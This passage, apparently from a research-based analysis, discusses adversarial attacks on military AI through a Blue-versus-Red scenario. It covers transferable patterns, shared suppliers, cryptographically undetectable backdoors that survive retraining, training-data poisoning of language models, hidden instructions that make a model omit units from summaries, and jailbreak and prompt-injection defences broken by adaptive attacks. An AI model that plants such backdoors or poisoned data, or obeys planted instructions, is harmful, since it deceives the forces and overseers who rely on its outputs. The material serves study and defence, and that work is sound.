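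Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that attacks built on Inception-v3 fooled a ViT much less often than attacks built on the ViT fooled Inception-v3. Two opponents with different models can therefore be unequally exposed to each other's attacks. If Blue's pattern works against Red, Blue can't infer that the same pattern, or a similar one, would work equally well against Blue.

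These rates may make transfer look easier than it is, because Wang and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success, even on a picture that the model would have misread without the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses only pictures that every tested system reads correctly before the attack. It warns that the usual protocol, which accepts any wrong answer and uses the 16-step limit, can overestimate transfer. Its own tests include attacks that must produce one chosen label, with limits of 16 steps and, as a deliberately harsh check, 4 steps. But Red doesn't need to keep its paint invisible, so a limit on pixel changes may understate what it could do.

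Vehicle detectors have to locate an object in a scene as well as identify it, and the closest evidence on such models comes from pedestrian detection. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes printable patches that worked across successive versions of YOLO, a popular family of detectors. Patches built on YOLO also worked on Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design, and vice versa. If Blue and Red both use some version of YOLO, a patch that works against one side's model may also work against the other's, even if one side upgrades to the newest version.

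Developers usually harden a model through adversarial training, in which they attack it during training so that it learns to resist. In tests on 2,000 photographs, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that models hardened this way blocked attacks built on ordinary models but were vulnerable to attacks built on other hardened models. Blue could therefore harden its vehicle model, find that its old pattern no longer works on it, and still be open to a pattern that Red computes on a hardened model of its own. Red might not gain anything by building its attack on an especially well-hardened model, though. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended models by how well they resisted direct attack, and a model's rank did not predict how well attacks built on it transferred to the others. This is compatible with the first finding because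 the ranking compared hardened models only with each other, not with ordinary ones.

All these figures come from vision models. For language models, *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) claims that it is always possible to construct attacks that transfer across all existing foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Even if that is right, a particular attack may not transfer, and the paper gives no transfer rates. Hidden instructions probably transfer for a simpler reason than shared features, which is that neither Red's model nor Blue's can reliably distinguish documents from orders. A sentence planted to make Red's model leave a brigade out of its summaries might well work on Blue's model too.

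Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, told policymakers that perhaps the scariest thing about attacks on AI was that an exploit developed on one model may work on several. In the table above, the rate at which attacks carry over between models ranges from 7.5 to 84.6 percent, so Blue would do better to measure its own exposure than to assume a figure.

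### Shared datasets, base models and suppliers

Blue and Red can also share a flaw because they built their models from the same parts. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) made a detector much like the ones in the Blue and Red example. They started with YOLOv3 trained on Microsoft's COCO photographs, then trained it further on Cars Overhead With Context, a collection of images of cars seen from above. Both collections are available to other researchers and to armies. If Red built its model this way, Blue would hardly need to capture a drone, because it could build a close surrogate by repeating the same steps. But if Blue had also built its own model this way, that model would resemble Red's just as closely.

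Language models make sharing harder to avoid because few organizations train a large one from scratch. Khlaaf and colleagues describe companies adapting commercial models for military customers. Scale AI offered US Special Operations Command what it called an "AI ammo-factory", and Primer Technologies advertised a platform that writes targeting reports from publicly available information. An attacker can reach these companies' customers without access to their military products, by placing malicious examples in web pages used to train the underlying models or by working through the people developers pay to label data and score answers. A military buyer usually can't trace where all of that data and labour came from. The US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, has said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and has advised against using them for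 operations.

None of this shows that opposing forces already run models from the same family. *Mind the Gap* discusses systems that American and Israeli forces use or that companies have offered them, and warns that adversaries could use the same commercial models because these are for sale. A flaw could reach both sides that way. To find out whether one has, an intelligence service would need to know which base model the opponent uses. It would need the same information to choose a good surrogate.

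Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that governments consider building separate military models from sources they can trace. This would remove flaws that come from a common supplier or from poisoned web pages, but it would do less about flaws that come from the objects the models learn to recognise. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, two armies could each train a model on their own aerial photographs of armoured vehicles, share no data or models, and still find that both models had learned some of the same fragile features.

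### Attacks designed to spare the attacker

Blue could try to make its pattern fool only Red. *Friend-safe evasion attack* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes a method meant to deceive an enemy's classifier on the battlefield without deceiving a friendly one. The method adjusts an image to make the enemy's model less likely to classify it correctly and, at the same time, the friendly model less likely to misclassify it. In tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the enemy's model misclassified every altered image and the friendly model classified them all correctly.

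This is the clearest evidence that attack and exposure can come apart, but the method asks a lot of the attacker. In a later version for face recognition, which the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes, the program minimizes

*L* = *L*(friend) + *L*(enemy) + *L*(distortion)

and it needs the responses of both classifiers at every step. Blue always has its own model but may not have Red's. If it uses a surrogate for Red's model, the pattern must transfer from the surrogate to Red without also transferring to Blue, which will be difficult if all three models are alike. Blue would also have to add a term for each ally's model and check the pattern again whenever anyone retrained theirs. And the method only makes the pattern useless to Red as a copy. Blue's model still has its other imperfections, which Red can look for with the same published techniques.

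Sometimes Blue's attack doesn't affect Blue's own systems, even if Blue does nothing to protect them. Woo and Lee fitted their patches to one detector that they knew completely, and they mention earlier work in which changing the camera strongly affected how reliably an attack worked. Blue's pattern might fail on Blue's drones because they carry a different camera, and it should have no effect if they use radar. An attack on training data can be just as specific. When Red painted red stars on its tanks in peacetime, it misled the model trained on Blue's photographs but did not affect Red's own model. If Red had slipped photographs of the starred tanks into a public collection, it could have misled its own models too, because anyone might train on that collection, including Red's engineers. Lohn notes that changing a single datapoint can sometimes harm a model.

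### Backdoors with a secret key

A backdoor can be more selective than any pattern. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a customer who pays an outside company to train a model. The company wants to deliver a model that passes every test but still lets the company control its output at will. Blue would be in the company's position only if it supplied Red's model or controlled the firm that did.

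One of their constructions uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can compute a valid signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge a new one. The company adds a signature check to the model, treating one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check and get the normal answer. If the signature is valid, the backdoor overrides the model and gives whatever answer the company chose. With the secret key, the company can turn almost any input into a trigger by changing it slightly.

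Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor like this exists for every training procedure, assuming there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. They show that no efficient test that only gives the model inputs and checks its outputs can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, and that someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't create another. The proof doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will stay hidden from a customer who inspects the model's internals, where the signature check may be visible.

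Another construction hides the backdoor even from a customer who has all the parameters and the training data. The proof covers only certain simple networks and relies on stronger assumptions, for example that some well-studied problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. This backdoor has an important weakness in war. Its trigger is the same secret quantity added to every input, so an observer who has seen one triggered input can trigger the model at will. Blue would reveal the secret to Red the first time it used the backdoor where Red could record the input.

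*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can understand its internals. It proves that the signature backdoor then stays both hidden and impossible to copy, provided the signatures are secure. However, the buyer has to accept a model it can't read, and a cautious army might refuse. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working design that hides a signature in the pixels of an image. This suits digital files better than physical objects, since a signature painted on a tank would have to survive being photographed from a moving drone. Goldwasser and colleagues say error-correcting codes can make their version less brittle.

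A signature backdoor in Red's model is not a shared flaw, because Blue's own model doesn't contain the signature check. Red also can't use a recorded trigger against anyone. Blue has to protect the secret key, as it would any other cipher key. Blue's engineers will still have learned that tests can't show that a model from a supplier they don't trust is safe, which is a good reason to re-examine Blue's own suppliers.

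The premise can become true later, however. Blue might plant its backdoor in an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, hoping that Red's engineers will use it. Years later, a contractor unaware of the operation might build Blue's supply software on the same model. Only a holder of Blue's key can exploit a backdoor that needs a signature, but if the backdoor has a simple trigger that Red has noticed in its own copy, Red can use it against Blue.

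The contractor would probably train the model further on Blue's supply records, but it can't count on this to remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a neural network, with one extra layer and at roughly the same size, so that further training by gradient descent doesn't change it. A contractor would presumably notice that training had no effect, so a careful attacker might make only the backdoor resistant to it. As a partial remedy, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the answers. This works if the noise is larger than the trigger, the change to the input that sets off the backdoor. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who expects the defence can use a larger trigger. Blue at least knows how large its own trigger is and could choose the right amount of noise, if the people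 who planted the backdoor are allowed to tell the contractor.

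## Why attacking a learned model is easier than defending it

Suppose Blue's tests show that the pattern its laboratory developed also hides Red's tanks from Blue's drones. Blue then has a reason to harden its vehicle-recognition model, if hardening works and leaves the model useful. Researchers have proposed many ways to harden image-recognition models, but other researchers have broken most of them. The attacker's advantage comes partly from the structure of the contest and partly from the limits of current defenses, which better defenses might overcome.

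### One working attack against every possible input

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker has to find only one way round a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A photograph in CIFAR-10, the collection of small images from the transfer experiments, consists of 3,072 colour values. If Red may move each value up or down by at most 8 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, it has 17 choices for each and about 10^3780 possible versions of that one photograph, far too many for Blue to test.

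Red also moves second, because Blue has to train its model before the battle. If Red then captures a drone, it can study the trained model at leisure and design an attack against it. Researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the defence an adaptive attack. Blue can retrain the model, but only after it notices the problem, and Red can then study the new version.

Repeated attempts help Red as well. Say that Blue puts a detector in front of its model and that the detector stops 99 percent of attacks. If Red makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

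1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

or about 99.3 percent. Red's chances are already better than even after 69 attempts. To keep the risk over 500 attempts down to 5 percent, Blue would need a detector that misses no more than about one attack in 9,700.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If Red sends the same picture 500 times, a detector that stopped it once will probably stop it every time. If Red learns from each failure, it will do better than the formula predicts. Someone typing at a language model can try 500 times in an afternoon, but Red might lose a tank with each attempt, and it needs some way to see whether the attempt worked. Blue's detector would also stop about 495 of the 500 attacks, which should alert Blue that it is under attack.

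### Training a model on attacks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's problem as a minimum over models of a maximum over attacks:

*min over θ of* E [ *max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)* ]

As before, *L* is the model's error, *θ* its parameters and *δ* the attacker's alteration. *S* is the set of alterations the attacker may use, for example all those that move no colour value by more than 8 steps. In the inner part of the formula, Red's job is to find the alteration of each picture that causes the largest error. E is the average of those worst errors over all pictures, and Blue's job is to find the parameters that make it as small as possible. Red moves second in this formula, picking *δ* after Blue has fixed *θ*.

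Adversarial training is a practical way to solve this problem approximately. It works as follows:

1. The computer takes a batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. For each picture it starts from a small random alteration and changes it step by step in the direction that raises the model's error. Whenever the alteration goes over the limit, the computer pulls it back.
3. It keeps the correct labels on the altered pictures and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error on them.
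4. It repeats this with the next batch and attacks the model as it now stands, so that the attacks keep pace with the defence.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues hardened their network by using seven attack steps per training picture. Each update to the model therefore needed seven extra gradient calculations, so training took roughly eight times as much computation. With normal training, the network recognized 95.2 percent of ordinary photographs. The hardened version recognized 87.3 percent of ordinary photographs and 45.8 percent of those altered by a stronger, 20-step attack. Handwritten digits were easier to defend, and the hardened model read 98.8 percent of ordinary digits and 89.3 percent under the strongest attack. A normal model fell from 99.2 to 6.4 percent under a simple attack.

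Hardening also requires a larger model. When the team trained small networks against strong attacks, some learned nothing and gave the same answer to every picture. That could be a problem for Blue if its model has to fit on a drone's computer.

The computer finds a bad alteration that may not be the worst, so a low error on the alterations it finds does not guarantee a low error on all of them. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and kept finding errors of similar size. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better. In the first serious outside test of that conjecture, Athalye and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 model with their own techniques, reduced its accuracy to 47 percent, and reported that their results did not invalidate the original claims.

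All of this applies only to attacks in *S*, the set Blue chose, and Red can use attacks outside it. The digit model's accuracy dropped sharply when the alterations became slightly larger than those it had trained on. Attacks can also differ in shape. A small limit on the change to each colour value covers faint noise spread over the whole picture, but not a sticker, which changes a few pixels completely. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on faint noise of this kind gives limited protection against other types of attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) judged ten hardened CIFAR-10 models by their worst result across several measures of the size of a change, and found an average gap of 23.5 percentage points. Blue's turret pattern is a large change in a small area, so a vehicle model that resists faint noise could score well on the standard tests and still miss the tank.

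### A guarantee within a radius

Some defences come with a proof that no alteration to the input below a certain size can change the model's answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed such a proof for a method that adds random noise to the input and works on large photographs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for backdoors.

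The computer makes many copies of a photograph and adds random noise to each. The noise follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation *σ*. An ordinary model labels every copy, and the method returns the most common label. Let *p_A* be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and *p_B* the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the answer stays the same for every alteration smaller than

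*R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))*

The function *Φ⁻¹* converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so *Φ⁻¹*(0.5) is 0 and *Φ⁻¹*(0.99) is about 2.33. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the only labels are "tank" and "no tank", the formula reduces to *R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)*. Suppose *σ* is 0.5 and 99 percent of the noisy copies are labeled "tank". Then *R* is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, and no alteration smaller than that can make the smoothed model miss the tank.

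The proof works because a small alteration barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one and most of the votes stay the same. In the example, an alteration of size 0.5 could at worst reduce the vote for "tank" from 99 to about 91 percent. "Tank" can lose its majority only if the alteration is larger than 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the votes alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any larger alteration there is some model that would produce the same votes before the alteration and a different answer after it.

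A radius of 1.16 is small. An alteration of size 1.0 could change 100 pixels by 25 steps out of 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps. On a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by a single step already comes to about 1.5, which is outside the certificate even though no one would notice the difference. Blue can add more noise to get a larger radius, but the noise also hides the tank. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand classes:

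| Radius | Noise level *σ* | Correct on ordinary photographs | Correct, with a certificate at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| **1.0** | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| **2.0** | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| **3.0** | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

For comparison, the ordinary ImageNet network that Athalye and colleagues used was right 78 percent of the time.

The certificate also has limits that a larger radius wouldn't remove. It guarantees that the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. It holds only with high probability, because the computer estimates *p_A* from a sample of noisy copies. Sampling also requires running the model many times for every photograph. If someone has poisoned the underlying model, smoothing certifies the poisoned model's answers. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions that certify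 regions of other shapes, and several negative results that point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models. For Blue, the main difficulty is that a painted pattern seen from a drone can easily be larger than any radius in the table.

### The record of published defences

Most proposed defences come with no proof that they work. Their designers show that known attacks fail and conclude that the model is robust. Athalye and colleagues examined nine such defences from papers accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as secure against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Two used forms of adversarial training. The other seven relied on what the team calls obfuscated gradients, which made it hard for an attacker to work out which changes to an input would raise the model's error. The changes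 that fooled the model still existed, and the team found other ways to search for them, breaking six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

Researchers responded by testing their defences more thoroughly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and got past every one. Most added no robustness at all. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried and used only well-known tools.

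Adding more defences didn't reliably help. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) showed that several weak defences together offered little more protection than each one alone. Tramèr and colleagues later found that many defences that their designers had combined with adversarial training left a model less robust than adversarial training alone.

The pattern has recurred with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve recent defences, some against prompt injection (the planting of hidden instructions) and others against jailbreaks, in which the user persuades a model to do something its developer has forbidden. The designers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, more than 90 percent succeeded against most of the twelve. The designers had usually tried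 a fixed list of old attacks or an automated search that took no account of their defence. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, consider this testing worse than that done on image models a decade earlier.

The three teams got past 32 of 34 defences, counting the partial success. That 94 percent isn't a failure rate for all defences, because Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate different ideas. They also say that some of the techniques may still be useful. The two studies of image models assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the defended model, and the language-model study assumed one with plenty of computing power. Red may have neither. But many of these defences had passed both their designers' tests and expert review, so an armed force without skilled attackers of its own might well have bought them.

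Tramèr and colleagues stress that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences and that someone has to adapt the attack to each one by hand. A weak defence may therefore go unbroken for a long time if the opponent has few people who can do this.

### The attempt to harden Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described an opponent trained to exploit KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program. The opponent got KataGo to build a ring of stones that KataGo evaluated as safe, then captured the ring. It was otherwise weak and lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat several top programs without a computer's help. These attacks worked even though Go should favour the defender, since the rules allow a limited number of moves and the best programs play far better than any person.

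*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences for the Go program KataGo. The first, which KataGo's developer had already introduced, added positions from the attack to the program's training. The hardened program never lost to the original attacker. The team then trained that attacker further against the hardened program, using 8 percent of the computing power that had gone into the defence, and it won 92 percent of its games with only a slight variation on the old trick. A different attacker found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then was blocked by a rule that forbids repeating a position. This attacker won 91 percent of its games when KataGo examined a moderate number of positions before each move.

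For the second defence, the team let an attacker and KataGo train against each other for nine rounds. The final program beat nearly every opponent it had faced in training, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the program, still won 81 percent of games against it. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the network type caused the weakness, but an adapted attacker won 78 percent of games against the new program.

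These results are evidence against the idea that a model becomes robust once it is good enough at its task. They are also evidence against attributing all of a model's vulnerability to a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, since Tseng and colleagues say that Go has no such fundamental trade-off. In their view, the offence-defence balance favours the attacker.

Some of their figures favour the defender, though. The fresh attacker's win rate fell from 81 to 4 percent when the program examined eight times as many positions per move. In the nine rounds of joint training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Learning to resist a known attack therefore takes relatively little computing power, and the difficulty lies in attacks the defender hasn't seen. If Blue's engineers could produce a wide enough variety of attacks on their own model, they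 might be able to train it against most of what Red is likely to try. Tseng and colleagues suggest the same for Go, and recommend looking for ways to generate attacks with less computing power.

### Poisoning with 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether poisoning gets harder as models grow and an attacker's few documents make up a smaller part of the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents were meant to plant a simple backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever it read a trigger phrase.

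The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The team saw the same pattern when it poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones needed.

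A defender who collects more data therefore gives the attacker more places to hide documents without making the attack harder. But the experiment tested narrow behaviours, and a backdoor that made a model leave one brigade out of its summaries might need more documents. The team also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the full training that developers give a model before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

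Poisoning also reverses the usual order, because the attacker has to act first. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender can inspect both the training data and the finished model after the attacker has chosen the poisoned documents. Blue has this advantage if it keeps its training data and searches it, but not if it buys a finished model from a company that won't show it the data.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

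RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks how well hardened image models perform. It tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and also invites outsiders to try adaptive attacks, as the paper *RobustBench* explains. In April 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 model recognized 93.68 percent of ordinary photographs and 73.71 percent of those altered by an attack under the same 8-step limit that Mądry and colleagues had used.

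| | Ordinary photographs | Photographs under attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Mądry and colleagues' hardened model, 2017** | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| **Leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, April 2026** | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| **Leading CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench** | 75.22% | 42.67% |

Hardened models have improved on both counts since 2017, and their error rate under attack has roughly halved, from 54 percent to 26 percent for the leading model. The comparison probably understates the progress, because AutoAttack is a tougher test than the one Mądry and colleagues used. The task is much harder with a hundred classes instead of ten. Under the same limit, the RobustBench leader in the last row of the table fails on more than half of the photographs under attack.

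Mądry and colleagues' results show most clearly how much hardening reduces accuracy, because they come from one type of network. Hardening it lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7.9 points. Today's leading hardened network is only 1.5 points below their unhardened network from 2017, but unhardened networks have also improved since then. *VanillaBench* (2026) allows a fairer comparison by matching 98 hardened CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with the accuracy of normally trained ones.

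One possible explanation for this drawback is that a model loses useful information when it learns to ignore the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues identified.

Whether the cost is acceptable depends on how often Red attacks, because Blue loses accuracy on every ordinary picture and gains it only on altered ones. Suppose Red alters a share *q* of the pictures that Blue's drones take, the unhardened model misreads all of those, and every mistake does equal harm. With the 2017 figures, the two models do equally well when

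95.2 × (1 − *q*) = 87.3 × (1 − *q*) + 45.8 × *q*

which gives a *q* of about 15 percent. Hardening is worthwhile only if Red alters more pictures than that. With today's leading model in place of the 2017 one, and the same unhardened network for comparison, the threshold drops to about 2 percent. In war the mistakes would not do equal harm, since Red would use its pattern on the tanks it most wants to protect, which lowers the threshold further.

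However, Blue might not match the new figures. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) introduced the leading model, whose developers added 300 million computer-generated images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Blue would need a way to generate realistic pictures of Red's vehicles in comparable numbers.

### Whether the advantage will last

Mądry and colleagues ended their 2017 paper with the hope that robust models "may be within current reach", which was too optimistic. Models have since improved on the CIFAR-10 test, but progress has lately been slow. The current leader dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026. The runner-up appeared to do better, scoring 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, until a further attack tailored to its defence lowered its score to 73.10 percent.

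An attacker will always need only one success, which is a reason to expect the asymmetry to last. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same is true of someone trying to break a cipher, and good ciphers hold. Nasr and colleagues also make the comparison with cryptography. Many security mechanisms are safe because breaking them would take more computing power than anyone has, and cryptographers define security against every attacker with limited computing power. Learned models have no equivalent guarantee yet. Randomized smoothing offers a proof, but only for small alterations, and Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors could break it in a day.

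Tseng and colleagues think it may be possible to defend a Go program fully, either by training it on a much larger collection of attacks or by using a different training method. But they warn that if researchers can't do this in a game with fixed rules, they will probably find it even harder in the open world. A battlefield is very different from a board game, since an enemy can change its paint, vehicles and tactics at will.

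Defenders of language models have recently made attacks slower, but not impossible. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question in a given field. For questions about biological misuse, the time rose roughly fortyfold, from minutes to several hours, between two models released about six months apart. The experts still found weaknesses in every system they tested. Nasr and colleagues report that automated attacks on language models are slow and expensive, and that skilled people regularly outperform these automated methods.

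A defense that experts can break in a few hours will not stop a state, which can assign a whole team to the problem for a year and may need the attack to work only once. But Blue's model only has to resist attack until Blue replaces it. If Red needs three months to break each version and Blue can field a new one every two, Red will finish each attack after Blue has replaced the model it targets, and the attack will work only if it transfers to the new version.

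## Whether these attacks work in the field

Most results that favour the attacker come from experiments that fed altered pictures straight into a model. Red can do that to Blue's drones only if it has already broken into Blue's network. Otherwise it has to change the scene in front of the camera, using a pattern that still works when it is printed and seen from a height and angle that Blue chooses, in whatever light there is. Blue may also have radar, and it will try to keep its model secret.

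### RAND's attempt to hide a Jeep

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at the American research organization RAND, examined how far these obstacles protect American military AI. Lohn was one of its seven authors. In the study's scenario, US forces search for a valuable enemy object using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. AI systems analyse all three, another program combines the results, and people review whatever the system reports. The enemy wants the system to report nothing. The study left out decoys that swamp the reviewers with false alarms, and attacks that begin by breaking into American networks.

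To test cameras, the team drove a Jeep through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attached printed patterns to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They had computed the patterns with full knowledge of the three detection models they wanted to fool. When they added the patterns to pictures digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. Outdoors, the patterns interfered with the models only up to about 100 feet, because the camera couldn't resolve them from higher up. Even at 100 feet, the models in the study's examples marked the Jeep as two objects, which would hardly have hidden it from a human reviewer.

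Zhang and colleagues concluded that at realistic distances an enemy might need patterns the size of football fields, which would be practical only for targets that seldom move. They also argued that even if a pattern fooled the model in 99 percent of video frames, at 30 frames a second the model would still detect the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough to track it.

Both arguments have weak points. The video calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, an assumption acknowledged in a note to the study. Consecutive frames show the same pattern from almost the same angle, so the misses will probably come in long runs. The distance argument depends on the lens. A pattern *s* metres wide covers *s / g* pixels if each pixel covers *g* metres of ground. For a given camera, *g* grows with distance, but a longer lens reduces it, and a lens that shows Blue the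 details of a distant truck will also show it the pattern. Blue's best answer, which the study recommends, is to train a model to recognize vehicles from so few pixels that any pattern on the roof blurs away.

The trial also used models poorly suited to the job. None had a category for Jeeps, two weren't designed for desert, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a pattern.

The team ran the radar tests entirely on a computer, simulating corner reflectors, which are cheap metal shapes that bounce a radar signal back to its source and appear as bright spots. With a reflector one foot wide on each vehicle, the model's score for finding and identifying vehicles fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. After the model was retrained on such images, its score recovered to 56. The bright spots might also prompt Blue to send a camera for a closer look. An enemy could instead transmit signals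 that put false objects into the radar image, but these could fool human analysts as well, so the enemy would have no reason to limit itself to signals that fool only AI.

For intercepted communications, the team altered recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers and measured how often a program identified the speaker correctly.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| **None** | 82% |
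| **Lower volume** | 75% |
| **Computed alteration that listeners can't hear** | 70% |
| **Ordinary static** | 56% |
| **Lower sampling rate** | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate means storing fewer measurements of the sound per second. A cut of only 10 percent considerably impaired speaker identification, and listeners didn't notice it. The computed alteration did less harm than static, but the comparison is unfair because its inventors designed it to fool programs that transcribe speech, not ones that identify speakers. It always fooled a transcription program when the team fed the file in directly, but failed when they played it into a microphone and sent it by radio. A newer method, FAKEBOB, had succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time when played through a loudspeaker, though such tests usually take place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker beside the microphone.

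The study concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to the US Defense Department than academic research implied. The researchers expected the field to change and advised the department to keep repeating published attacks to see which ones worked in practice.

### Outdoor tests since RAND's

Woo and Lee put printed patterns of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs, then filmed the cars from 40 metres above a side street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. Both heights exceed the roughly 30 metres at which RAND's patterns stopped working. On the street, the patterns cut the detector's average confidence in detecting vehicles to between 20 and 34 percent of normal. Over the car park, the figure was 21 percent in one shaded test and 75 percent in one sunny test. RAND's height limit is therefore not general, although a detector may still report a car at reduced confidence.

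Their results also show that simulations can poorly predict how well a pattern works outdoors, so an army relying on them could choose the wrong one. In simulation, strips placed around the car reduced confidence by 86 percent, compared with 73 percent for a pattern on its roof. In the street tests, the strips did worse than the roof pattern, leaving 43 and 75 percent of the normal confidence.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tried to narrow this gap by accounting for physical limits when computing the decals. They measured which colours their printer could produce, kept the decal small enough for a flat panel on a vehicle, and removed detail too fine for the camera. Each image pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a decal two metres wide was about 36 pixels across. They compared every decal with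 a control of the same size. In simulation, the computed decals beat the controls by at most 2.6 percentage points on any object detector. Most of the apparent success against detectors came from putting any object on the vehicle.

The decals that Shrestha and colleagues printed had no detectable effect in the physical test. This is only weak evidence that the decals don't work, because the test could rule out only success rates above 13.3 percent and the simulation had predicted 12.1 percent. Shrestha and colleagues also cite an earlier outdoor trial by Du and colleagues, in which patches on and near cars worked against an overhead detector. Results since 2022 are mixed, and the successes depend heavily on height, light and placement.

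Woo and Lee's simulations also suggest that much of the effect doesn't require optimization. A random pattern on the roof cut the detector's precision score from 56 to 20, and an optimized one cut it to 6. The random pattern therefore produced about 72 percent of the optimized pattern's reduction, and anyone could paint it without knowing anything about the model.

All these tests used vehicles that the researchers controlled. When DARPA made the case for SABER, its 2025 red-team programme, it wrote that "theoretical" attacks on AI had not been demonstrated in operational settings and that the operational risks were largely unknown. DARPA's position is more cautious than RAND's. The lack of demonstrations could mean that the attacks fail, that nobody capable has tried them, or that someone has tried them and kept quiet, as an army with a working pattern would have good reason to do.

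### What the attacker has to know

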